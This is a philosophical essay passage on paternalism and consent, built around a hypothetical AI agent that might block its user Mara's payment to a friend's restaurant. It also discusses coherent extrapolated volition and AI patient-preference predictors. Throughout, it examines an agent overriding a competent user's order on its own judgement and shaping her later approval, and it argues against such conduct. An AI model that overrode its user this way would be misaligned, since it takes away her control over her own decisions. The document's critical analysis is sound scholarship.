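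Rawls's condition differs from VanDeVeer's test in requiring that a preference be "not irrational". Suppose that Mara, when well, says she would rather be poor than let a friend fail. VanDeVeer's test accepts this as her view, but Rawls's condition lets the intervener decide whether the preference is rational, and perhaps discard it.

### Five ways of improving Mara

The condition that completes "She would agree if ..." can range from modest to extreme. Philosophers speak of idealized consent when the imagined person is an improved version of the real one. The table orders five improvements by how much the imagined woman usually differs from the one who gave the order.

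| Change | What happens to Mara's aims | How the agent could check her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one false belief | They stay the same | Tell her about the rent |
| Restore capacity | Her usual aims return | Ask her when she is well |
| Supply full information | They may change | It can't |
| Supply full rationality | They may change or disappear | It can't |
| Substitute a reasonable person | They disappear | Her answer no longer matters |

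Correcting a false belief does not change Mara's aims. She wants to back a restaurant that can survive, and she thinks this one can. If she learns about the rent and cancels, she does so for a reason she already had.

Asking what a person would consent to if her capacity were restored preserves her usual aims, but it requires a judgement about which aims those are. If she has been loyal to a friend for twenty years, that loyalty isn't a symptom of mania just because she expresses it more forcefully during a manic episode.

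Full information is a much stronger idealization. If Mara vividly understood every way her life could go, she might stop caring about restaurants, or about money. We could then no longer say she had found a better way to get what she wanted, because she would want something else.

Full rationality can mean only choosing effective ways to achieve one's ends, or it can also require the ends to be sensible. In the first sense, a rational Mara might notice that lending her friend 5,000 pounds would help as much as giving him 40,000. She would keep her aims, and rationality would change her less than full information does. The second sense may rule out putting a friend's dream above her own old age. If it does, the intervener's idea of a good life replaces Mara's aims in the argument.

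What a reasonable person would accept can be useful evidence about a stranger. But that reasonable person is someone other than Mara, and anything we infer about her this way would apply equally to her neighbor.

The last column suggests that only the two modest kinds of hypothetical consent can be checked in practice. The agent can give Mara a fact she lacks, or wait until she is well, and then ask her whether she consents. Nobody can interview a fully informed or fully rational Mara, so nobody can find out if the agent has misrepresented her.

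### Theories of full information

Several philosophers have nevertheless used a fully informed self to define what is good for a person, because people's actual wants can rest on mistakes. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but wouldn't benefit from it because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable.

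Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive count as rational. Peter Railton (1986) appealed instead to the advice of an idealized self. On his view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

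The adviser is needed because a fully informed person has no reason to look up information that the uninformed person needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88, gives the example of a man who wants to see a film. He would benefit from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of him wouldn't want to, since he would already know them. Similarly, a fully informed Mara wouldn't want to read the restaurant's accounts, so we have to ask what she would want the uninformed Mara to do.

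Even this version has trouble when an adviser knows something they can't reliably pass on. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Yonatan Shemmer (2011) argues that my informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, so what it can reasonably want is limited by what it could reliably tell me. Suppose the informed Mara knows that a famous critic will visit next month and save the restaurant. The real Mara has no reason to expect this, so it is unclear in what sense she should now want to invest.

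Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88's summary, he argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to judge another fairly. To compare a cautious life with a reckless one, the adviser might have to live the first, forget it, live the second, and then remember both. This might leave her insane or a poor judge of both lives. She might even find ordinary life so poor compared with her own condition that she would advise Mara to die.

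Sobel also objected that idealizing one person could produce too many advisers. Mara has different outlooks at 30 and at 60, and the fully informed versions of her at those ages might disagree about the restaurant. J. David Velleman identified another source of disagreement in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988). People can represent the same facts in different ways, and the choice affects what they want. Mara could learn from a column of figures, or from a film of her friend stacking chairs on the last night, that the restaurant may close. Both would be accurate, and no fact determines which is the ideal way to inform her.

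Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that one person could take in all the information. How people understand an experience depends partly on their character, and a timid person can't fully appreciate a life that only a bold one could enjoy. An adviser who could appreciate every life would need a character so unlike Mara's that Mara could fairly ask why she should take the advice.

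These objections are serious for anyone who wants to define a person's good, but they have little force against modest corrections. Learning about unpaid rent, for example, doesn't require living every possible life. The objections also leave open the separate question of permission. Even if a perfect adviser existed and knew what was good for Mara, the adviser would only be giving her advice, which competent adults are free to ignore.

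### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin described the political danger of such ideas in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, but he objected to the further claim that they aren't being coerced, because their "real" selves have willed it without their knowledge. A ruler who believes this can ignore what people want, and even torture them, in the name of what they would want if they were wiser. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he does choose.

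The agent could explain a block to Mara by saying, "I'm stopping this against your wishes because I think it will ruin you," or by saying, "I'm stopping this because it's what you really want." In the first explanation, the agent admits that there is a conflict, and Mara can argue with its reason. Under the second, any protest she makes counts as further proof that her real self isn't speaking.

Enoch agrees with Berlin about politics. A dictatorship that happened to suit everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, he writes, because the people it governed would have no say. He also notes that we may not want the state to diagnose citizens' deep commitments or decide which parts of them are central. An AI company that let its agents make these judgments about millions of customers would raise a similar concern.

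The best reply to Berlin is to limit idealization to the person's own standards. Desire-based theories of well-being rest on a similar idea, which *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes as the intuition that we shouldn't judge how well someone's life goes by ends completely alien to her own. Mara wants her money to keep the restaurant open, so telling her that it probably won't do so corrects her by a standard she accepts, while telling her that she ought to care less about her friend doesn't. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies on the related idea of what a person would endorse on reflection.

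This reply removes most of the impersonation, but it is weak when Mara's standards conflict, as security and loyalty do tonight. An agent could describe either choice as faithful to her, and by picking one it would settle the question she was deciding. Her standards can show that she has a fact wrong or has overlooked something, but they often can't show which of two things she should give up. In those cases, only her actual choice can settle the question.

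### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of idealized consent is Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for the goal people should give a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He argued that a list of moral rules would be dangerous because the people writing it might leave something out or get something wrong. He suggested that the machine should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and start from that.

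Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake.

Yudkowsky measures how far a volition lies from the person who holds it. At a short distance, the person, Fred in his example, would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, Fred would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find his own supposed wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should stay within the short distance, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that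 settles it", which is very close to the rule that a competent refusal defeats hypothetical consent.

Yudkowsky proposed that the machine go further and act on our coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had developed together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine should need much more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent a disaster, though later in the same essay he doubted whether such rules belonged in the initial design. He intended the extrapolation mainly as a first step, which might produce a quite different system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, describes the idea as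 a goal only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims.

The main objection is that extrapolation may not yield a single answer. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says one of the proposal's main problems is that human values may not converge. Billions of people start from different values, and Velleman's point suggests that even one person could end up wanting different things depending on how she received the information. The designers would have to choose a method of extrapolation, and that choice might determine the result. They could ask which method people would choose after ideal reflection, but answering that question already requires a method of extrapolation.

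Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a partial answer, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine could simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain like a parliament. This would combine the views of Sobel's many advisers into one verdict. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky called it the best model anyone had yet offered. Another reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts that it settles conflicts of value between people. The designers would also have to choose the voting rules.

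Even if the wishes did converge and the machine predicted them perfectly, its accuracy would give it no more right to intervene, just as Enoch's daughter would have no more right to withhold the salt if she could predict her father's idealized wishes without error. Yudkowsky's limit for human helpers rests on their poor judgement and their urge to meddle, faults that a well-designed machine might not have. He did provide a way out, since the machine is supposed to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions reject the arrangement. The extrapolation includes the wishes of living people, among them their wish for freedom, but the power to stop the machine belongs to the people we would become, who might decline to use it even if living people were asking them to.

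## When an AI predicts what a person would consent to

Doctors often have to rely on hypothetical consent. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when they face an important treatment decision, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. Six months after doctors resuscitated her, she is in a persistent vegetative state and a feeding tube keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

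Some researchers think software could help answer that question. If a program can work out from S's emails and medical records what she would want, an agent with ten years of Mara's messages could presumably do the same for Mara, although Mara, unlike S, is awake and the agent can ask her.

### How often relatives predict correctly

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative. In many countries surrogates have to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that this standard combines the factual question of what the patient would choose in this situation if she had capacity with the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Software can help only with the factual question.

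Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for surrogate decisions. Surrogates look first for wishes the patient expressed in advance. If there are none, they use substituted judgement, asking what her values and past choices suggest she would want. They fall back on her best interests only if they know too little about her to do this.

Researchers test surrogates by asking people who still have capacity which treatments they would accept in imaginary situations, then asking their relatives to guess the answers. Howard and colleagues report in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that relatives guess correctly 54 to 68% of the time, when tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. Talking about preferences beforehand makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but may not make them more accurate, according to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples.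 Deciding is also hard on surrogates, and Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of those who decided for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Neither family members nor programmers who rely on patients' past statements can expect to be right about all of these people.

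### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program called the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, sex, religion and education. They would then fit a statistical model of how preferences vary with these facts. If most young women from backgrounds like S's would refuse long-term tube feeding, the program would predict that S would probably refuse it too.

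Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use such a prediction. Doctors and surrogates could treat it as an aid to discussion, follow it unless a surrogate objected, or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Under the last rule, whichever side of S's family disagreed with the program would have to prove it wrong.

Ten years later, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4. It starts with an ordinary language model, which has learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of other people's writing. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text by or about one patient, until its output resembles hers. This text could include her emails, blog posts, medical records, shopping history and answers to questionnaires. To give her medical records more influence than her shopping history,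 developers could train the model on the records more times.

S's family could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict whether she would want the feeding to continue, and the prediction might differ from the one for most women like her. The P4 is also supposed to estimate how strong her preferences are and how much she would want her family to be involved.

### What the tests have found

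People argued about these programs for years without having one to test. In March 2025, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues reported in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that nobody had yet built a working predictor for clinical use.

That September, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, presented a first proof of concept. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used facts that doctors could probably find in medical records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models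 predicted participants' choices better than their partners did.

So a program that had only demographic data predicted this choice better than people's partners did. That comparison is more informative than the 70.6% figure, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer. But the comparison covers only one decision, and the participants were answering a survey rather than receiving intensive care.

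In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients created from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group explained that it was unclear whether models could predict the choices of individuals who differed, because such results came from patients with similar preferences, so GPT-4 may have learned what a typical patient wants.

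*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found direct evidence of this weakness. The researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, then had the models predict more of that person's decisions. The examples hardly improved the predictions. A small neural network trained on the same examples got 82% right, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. Fine-tuning may work better than adding examples to a prompt.

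Supporters of the P4 often cite a more encouraging result from Stanford and Google DeepMind. Researchers there interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. It scored about 85%, which is the model's agreement with people's answers divided by how well people agreed with themselves two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched only 68% of their answers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, rightly write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the interview study doesn't show that a model can reach it.

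These programs have correctly predicted people's medical treatment choices about 70% of the time, slightly better than relatives at their best. Current language models are much more capable than GPT-4 and may do better.

### Whether the prediction follows the patient's reasons

Critics of the demographic predictor argue that even a correct prediction can fail to respect a patient if it depends on the wrong kind of evidence. For example, if the surveys recorded insurance status and it helped predict who refuses tube feeding, the program would use S's insurance status, although she might have been appalled that it could affect whether she lived. On this view, people who decide for S should rely only on considerations she herself would have relied on.

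The P4 is partly an answer to this objection, since it uses S's own words. Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, doubted that this was enough. They argued that a language model can't understand a patient's reasoning and might fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data.

In their 2026 defence, Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates don't need to know the reasons for a patient's preference. Suppose Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. Knowing this would help his surrogates even if they didn't know why. They add that the model can generate possible reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite an email in which a patient, John, wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

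It helps to know what Grandpa wants, but his reasons also matter when his situation differs from the one he had in mind. If he refused treatment because he was afraid of burdening his daughter, he might accept it once she had paid help, but the help would make no difference if he refused because he hated hospitals. Surrogates who know only that he refused can't tell whether he still would.

A patient's digital footprint also records much behavior that has little to do with her considered values. Several critics point out that people use social media to present the version of their lives they want others to see. Earp and colleagues answer that people do this in formal care planning too, for instance by emphasizing family or religion, and that patients could exclude any source they don't trust. This is a fair reply about self-presentation, but planning conversations are at least about medical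 treatment, whereas a program has to infer a patient's wishes about feeding tubes from data such as her shopping.

Some people may not want a program to predict their wishes. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. This is a good reason to offer predictors, but not to use them on people who object. The P4 is supposed to predict how a patient would want others to make the decision, but this is circular for someone who rejects prediction, because the program would have to predict her objection to its use. It would be better to ask people, while they can still answer, whether they want a predictor used.

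### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised model is no use, regardless of what the patient has written. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

Suppose that a month earlier Alice had written to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine. A model fine-tuned on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family could learn more by reading the message itself, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, and fine-tuning removes this context.

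If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in other people's writing, and that answer may sound like her. Her family can't tell that it has no basis in anything she wrote, because nobody can reliably trace such an answer back to particular messages.

Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is one with conflicting evidence. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she was afraid they would judge her. The model will probably reproduce the view that appears most often.

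Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find Alice's relevant statements and quote them, with dates and sources, under headings for and against treatment. Her family and doctors would decide what the statements meant. Marchegiani admits that this would be worse for privacy, since a search of Alice's messages might reveal an affair to her husband.

Her argument is convincing when a patient has left a clear statement or none at all, but many patients leave only weak clues. Alice might have written about her love of running, her horror of her grandmother's nursing home, and an operation she refused because it was risky. None of these settles the question, though together they might make one answer more likely. A search tool could show them to her relatives, but the relatives would have to combine them into a prediction of what she would want, which relatives aren't very good at.

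The search tool also involves more interpretation than Marchegiani suggests. Her sample results list Alice's organ donor registration as evidence against life support, but many people who want every possible treatment are also willing to donate their organs after death. It might be better to give a family both the prediction and the statements, and to warn them when there are too few statements to support the prediction.

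### What the predictor should aim at

Near the end of their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues concede to another critic, Schwan, that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, rather than predict what she would in fact choose. It should leave out choices that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotion. For instance, they would not reject a drip merely because a morbid fear of needles had kept the patient from consenting when she had capacity.

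For an unconscious patient this may be the right result, and it is consistent with Enoch's view of the man afraid of needles. But the predictor would then have to decide which of the patient's refusals expressed her values and which expressed only her fears. It would be predicting what an improved version of her would choose, rather than what she would choose if her capacity were restored.

It also makes the accuracy scores less relevant. Researchers can compare a prediction with what people say they would choose, as Starke and colleagues did, but they have no comparable record of what fits people's deeper values. If the P4 predicts that a woman would accept a drip and she says she would refuse it, the prediction may be wrong, or it may fit her deeper values while her answer reflects fear. Researchers can't tell which from the comparison, so a developer could explain away any error.

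### Helping people choose in advance

Funer and Hempeler would like developers to put as much effort into helping people decide before they lose capacity as into predicting what they would choose. One reason is that a written decision is better evidence than an inference. They also argue, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that an advance directive is more than evidence, because the person who writes one is making a decision. Marco Annoni made a similar objection to the P4. If S once told a friend that she would hate to live on a feeding tube, she revealed a preference but didn't decide anything.

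It isn't always clear whether a person has consented or only would consent if asked. Marchegiani imagines a patient who discusses organ donation with a friend over many messages and concludes that she wants to be a donor. This looks like a decision, even though she never filled in a form.

Apps can already guide people through hypothetical illnesses and help them record what they would want. Funer and Hempeler suggest that a predictor could help by proposing answers for users to accept or change. Earp and colleagues welcome similar ideas but don't think planning can replace prediction. Decades of campaigns have had limited success in getting people to write advance directives, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

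This is a strong reply in cases like S's, since few healthy 26-year-olds expect to need a directive. Proposing answers is a promising compromise if people think about them, but someone who clicks "accept" on forty answers in a waiting room has hardly decided more than someone who never saw the form.

### When the person can be asked

All these proposals were originally meant for people who can't say what they want. For adults with capacity, Wilkinson and colleagues say, the patient's wishes should guide doctors. If she refuses a heart transplant, they must not operate, however much it would benefit her.

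Developers have nevertheless started to build predictors for people who can answer for themselves. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a program that learns what matters to users from imaginary cases, then suggests treatments and shows which values led to each suggestion. NUS Medicine calls it a "patient co-pilot" and reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. A suggestion is only advice if the patient remains free to reject it, but it would replace her consent if doctors acted on it without asking her.

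Suppose Mara's agent can predict with 90% accuracy whether she would consent to having a payment blocked if she knew all the facts. Most people mean most of the orders they give, so suppose also that she would consent to a block for only 20 of every 1,000 payments she orders. If the agent predicts tonight that she would consent, that doesn't make it 90% likely that she would, for the same reason that most alarms for a rare condition can be false.

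| | Agent predicts consent | Agent predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| She would consent to a block (20 orders) | 18 | 2 |
| She would refuse a block (980 orders) | 98 | 882 |

The agent predicts consent 116 times and is wrong 98 times (84%). Her order is also evidence of what she wants, and in this example it is better evidence than the prediction, because the prediction is usually wrong when the two conflict.

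A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect prediction would give it no more right to block the payment than Enoch's daughter had to withhold the salt. Mara can permit the block, but predicting that she would agree doesn't count as getting her permission.

Even if the agent already knows whether Mara would consent to a block, asking her lets her propose something else. Told about the unpaid rent, she might say, "Send him 5,000 tonight and ask to see the accounts." Asking takes one message, and her reply can also show the agent that it was wrong.

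The prediction can still help the agent decide what to tell her. If it expects the unpaid rent to change her mind, it should mention the rent first.

If Mara is manic and lacks capacity, her case is more like S's, and a prediction of what she would want when well becomes relevant again. But an answer the agent didn't predict is not evidence that she lacks capacity.

### Inferring motives from behavior

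Other systems try to work out why people do things, so that an agent can serve needs they haven't mentioned. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, DAWN, built at Stanford. DAWN takes screenshots while someone uses a computer, and a language model describes what the person is doing. Another model looks for patterns in each day's descriptions and infers motives from them, then combines the results from several days into broader conclusions. DAWN uses these conclusions to suggest how an agent could help with the person's current tasks.

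The same behavior can support very different conclusions. The researchers give the example of someone who juggles administrative tasks. She may be taking on too much if she has also volunteered for extra work in her lab, or procrastinating if she has left many urgent tasks unfinished.

Nine people rated DAWN's conclusions about them on a scale from −3 to 3. The conclusions averaged 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72 for an existing system that mostly described what people did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants found DAWN's conclusions much more revealing. Twelve other people rated DAWN's suggestions and those of an agent that had only information about the task. On a seven-point scale, DAWN's suggestions scored 4.60 for meeting underlying needs, and the other agent's scored 3.84. People found both equally useful for the immediate task.

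By participants' own accounts, DAWN can therefore help people, but these studies were small and observed most participants for only a few days. One woman complained that it had watched her during spring break and drawn conclusions that didn't fit her usual self. A more worrying error involved a man who liked cooking with friends. DAWN concluded that this conflicted with his research and that the conflict was bad for him, but its screenshots could support only the first conclusion. He wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem.

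Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a system like this could become paternalistic, especially because AI often presents subjective judgements as authoritative. They recommend letting users edit its suggestions or start with their own ideas. In the study, participants saw the suggestions and could judge them. An agent that acted on its suggestions without showing them to anyone would lack this protection.

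Suppose Mara's agent concludes from her messages that she gives money to friends because she feels guilty about being better off. It could ask her whether guilt has anything to do with the restaurant, and she might find the question useful. But if it blocked the payment for that reason, it could take her protests as a sign of how guilty she feels, which would put her in the position Berlin warned about.

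## Approval given after the intervention

Mara's agent could also defend blocking her payment by predicting that she will be glad about it at the weekend. This seems stronger than a claim about what an improved Mara would want, because the real Mara will either approve or not. But the agent has to act before it knows whether she will approve, and it could influence her approval by talking to her afterwards about what it did.

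### Gerald Dworkin's wager

Gerald Dworkin introduced this defence in 1972 to justify parental paternalism. Children are bad at waiting for rewards and judging their future interests, so parents may restrict them, and sometimes must. Dworkin thought the child's later view limits this power. He called parental paternalism a "wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. The justification is future-oriented consent, which depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child wants now.

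He was wary of extending this to adults, and cited Berlin's warning against claiming that coercion only carries out their real will.

Later approval still appears in Dworkin's discussion of seat belts. He imagined a man who knows the accident figures but insists that fastening the belt is too much bother. Dworkin wrote that if a crash badly injured this man, he would admit that the bother wasn't so great.

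The man in this example, though, is looking back after a crash. Most people who leave their belts undone on a given day arrive safely, and they could say they had saved themselves some trouble. Regret after a loss doesn't show that the risk was a bad one to take, just as a lottery winner's delight doesn't show that buying the ticket was sensible. Mara will probably be glad of the block if the restaurant closes in June and furious if it is full every night. Her reaction would mostly depend on how the restaurant did, which has little to do with whether the agent was entitled to stop her.

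### Carter's conditions

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, remarked that Dworkin had not followed up his own idea, and tried to build a general theory on actual consent. People have a right not to be coerced, and they can give it up by consenting. Carter held that they can do this after the event. VanDeVeer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her condition, which a person can meet in any of these ways:

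1. She explicitly consents before the intervention.
2. She explicitly consents after it.
3. After it, she is disposed to consent, either when someone asks her or when she learns a relevant fact.

Carter had already stated the exceptions in her thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974). She argued that paternalism is justified only if the person consents, or is disposed to consent once someone supplies a fact or corrects a logical error. She held that either is also sufficient, unless the intervener obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or the person gives consent only because of missing information or a logical error.

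Suppose Mara hears about the unpaid rent on Saturday and says she is relieved that the payment didn't go through. Carter's conditions then seem to justify the agent's block. They don't seem to justify it if she says instead that she knew about the rent and the agent had no right to interfere.

Requiring later consent has an odd result in the case of Mill's unsafe bridge. If the man whom a bystander pulls back never approves, the bystander acted wrongly, however sensible it was to seize him. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* (another name for soft paternalism) gives a more plausible account. If the man condemns the interference, any further interference is wrong, but the first was justified as long as nobody knew he would object. On this account, the danger and the man's ignorance of it justify the rescue, and the bystander must stop if the man then objects.

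Applied to Mara, the argument from later consent has this form:

1. An intervention does not wrong a person who validly consents to it.
2. Consent given afterwards has the same effect as consent given beforehand.
3. Mara will validly consent to the block afterwards.
4. Therefore, the block does not wrong her.

Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise. The other two are much less secure.

### Whether consent can work backwards

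VanDeVeer found it mysterious that someone could give up a right after another person had overridden it. Chwang (2009) replied in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that objections to later consent apply equally to consent given in advance, which everyone accepts.

Chwang first distinguished consent from gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, you can be glad he did it once you learn about the scorpion and still demand payment for the bag. You can also consent without being glad, as when you agree to eat at a friend's favorite restaurant but would prefer your own. Chwang concluded that consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this afterwards as easily as beforehand.

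This distinction weakens the agent's prediction as a justification for intervening, even if the prediction is right. On Saturday Mara may be delighted to have her savings and still want to get rid of the agent. In Chwang's terms, she would then be grateful without having consented.

His account of consent is less convincing. As he half suggests, not minding afterwards resembles forgiveness, and we forgive people for things they shouldn't have done. If I forgive you a debt, that doesn't mean you never owed it. The comparison with advance consent also leaves out the power to refuse. Until the payment goes through or the offer closes, Mara can decide what happens by refusing. By Saturday the friend's offer has expired, and she can only say what she thinks of what happened.

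Chwang discussed a much more serious objection, in which a man has sex with a woman despite her refusal because he has good reason to expect that she won't mind the next day. That is rape, whatever she says later. Chwang mainly replied that sex requires special rules, since a refusal at the time also overrides permission that she gave the day before. A simpler explanation is that a competent refusal overrides predicted consent just as it overrides hypothetical consent. Ignoring a refusal is far worse in sexual matters than in financial ones, but predicted consent doesn't justify it in either case.

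### Approval that never comes or doesn't last

An intervener who relies on later consent has to act without it. VanDeVeer objected that lightning might kill the person before she could consent, so chance would decide whether the intervention was permissible.

Chwang answered that advance consent can fail by chance too. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but someone tampers with the evidence so that the surgeon reasonably believes she agreed. If we judge acts by the actual facts, the surgeon lacked consent, and so did the intervener whose subject died. If we judge by what people had good reason to believe, both acted permissibly. Chwang argued that advance consent and later approval are in the same position under either standard.

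This solves the lightning problem, but the justification now depends on how good the prediction is. A surgeon who has doubts can go back and ask the patient, but Mara's agent can't ask her Saturday self, and her present self is telling it to pay. Her order is evidence against the forecast that she will approve, just as it was evidence against the prediction that she would consent.

Approval can also change repeatedly. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked how many times a person may change her mind about a past intervention before we stop revising our judgement of it. Mara might be grateful in April, when the restaurant cuts its hours, and bitter in August, when a chain buys it for a high price. Chwang pointed out that people also waver before an intervention, so everyone needs a rule for such cases. He cited Feinberg's view that the most voluntary decision should count. That rule doesn't always favor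 the later decision, because reckless Mara may have been thinking as clearly at 3 a.m. as she ever does. Without such a rule, an agent that chooses when to ask her could wait until she is likely to approve.

### Approval that the intervention produced

Suppose a scientist kidnaps a man and brainwashes him into approving of the kidnapping. His approval is sincere and may last for the rest of his life, but it does not justify the kidnapping. Carter's exception for warped preferences covers this case. Chwang's explanation is that brainwashing bypasses the person's reasoning, whereas the man on the bridge uses his own reason to decide whether he minds.

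Chwang admitted that upbringing is harder to classify. Cult members restrict their children and also teach them values that will later lead the children to approve of the restrictions. Ordinary parents do much the same. He thought only some ways of causing approval are legitimate, but left it to others to say which.

An intervention can also produce approval without anyone intending it to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people adjust their desires to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, reported a similar effect in an experiment where photography students each kept one of two prints. Students who couldn't swap their print afterwards liked it more than those who could. A permanent block on Mara's payment might therefore win more approval than one she could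 lift, even though it restricts her more.

A better test than Chwang's is whether the approval is independent of the intervention. The person should judge the intervention by what she already cared about, not by values that it, or the intervener's later efforts, gave her. The man on the bridge passes this test because he wanted to live before anyone seized him, even though he learned about the rotten planks afterwards. The kidnapped man fails it. The facts she relies on have to be independent too, because an agent could leave Mara's values alone and still get her approval by showing her only the bad news about the restaurant.

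This test may be too strict for children. A child whose parents make her practise the piano may love music at twenty because of the practice. Somebody has to shape a child's values, since she starts with so few, but an agent can't use that reason to justify changing Mara's values.

L. A. Paul identified a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some choices, such as having a child, change what people care about, and nobody can fully know beforehand what the result will be like. Paul's fictional example is the chance to become a vampire. The vampires all say they love it, but they are judging as vampires. If they had refused, they might have been just as content to be human.

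Investing in the restaurant could change Mara in a similar way. If the payment goes through, she may spend her evenings there, make new friends, and come to see her old caution as fear. If the agent blocks it, she may keep valuing security and be glad she still has it. The agent would be right to predict she will approve of the block, but she would also have approved of the payment.

An intervener should therefore consider how the person would feel later, both with and without the intervention. The man on the bridge would favor the rescue either way, since he will be glad if a bystander pulls him off and, if nobody does and he survives the fall, he will wish that somebody had. Mara may approve of whichever outcome occurs, in which case her later approval gives the agent no reason to prefer one.

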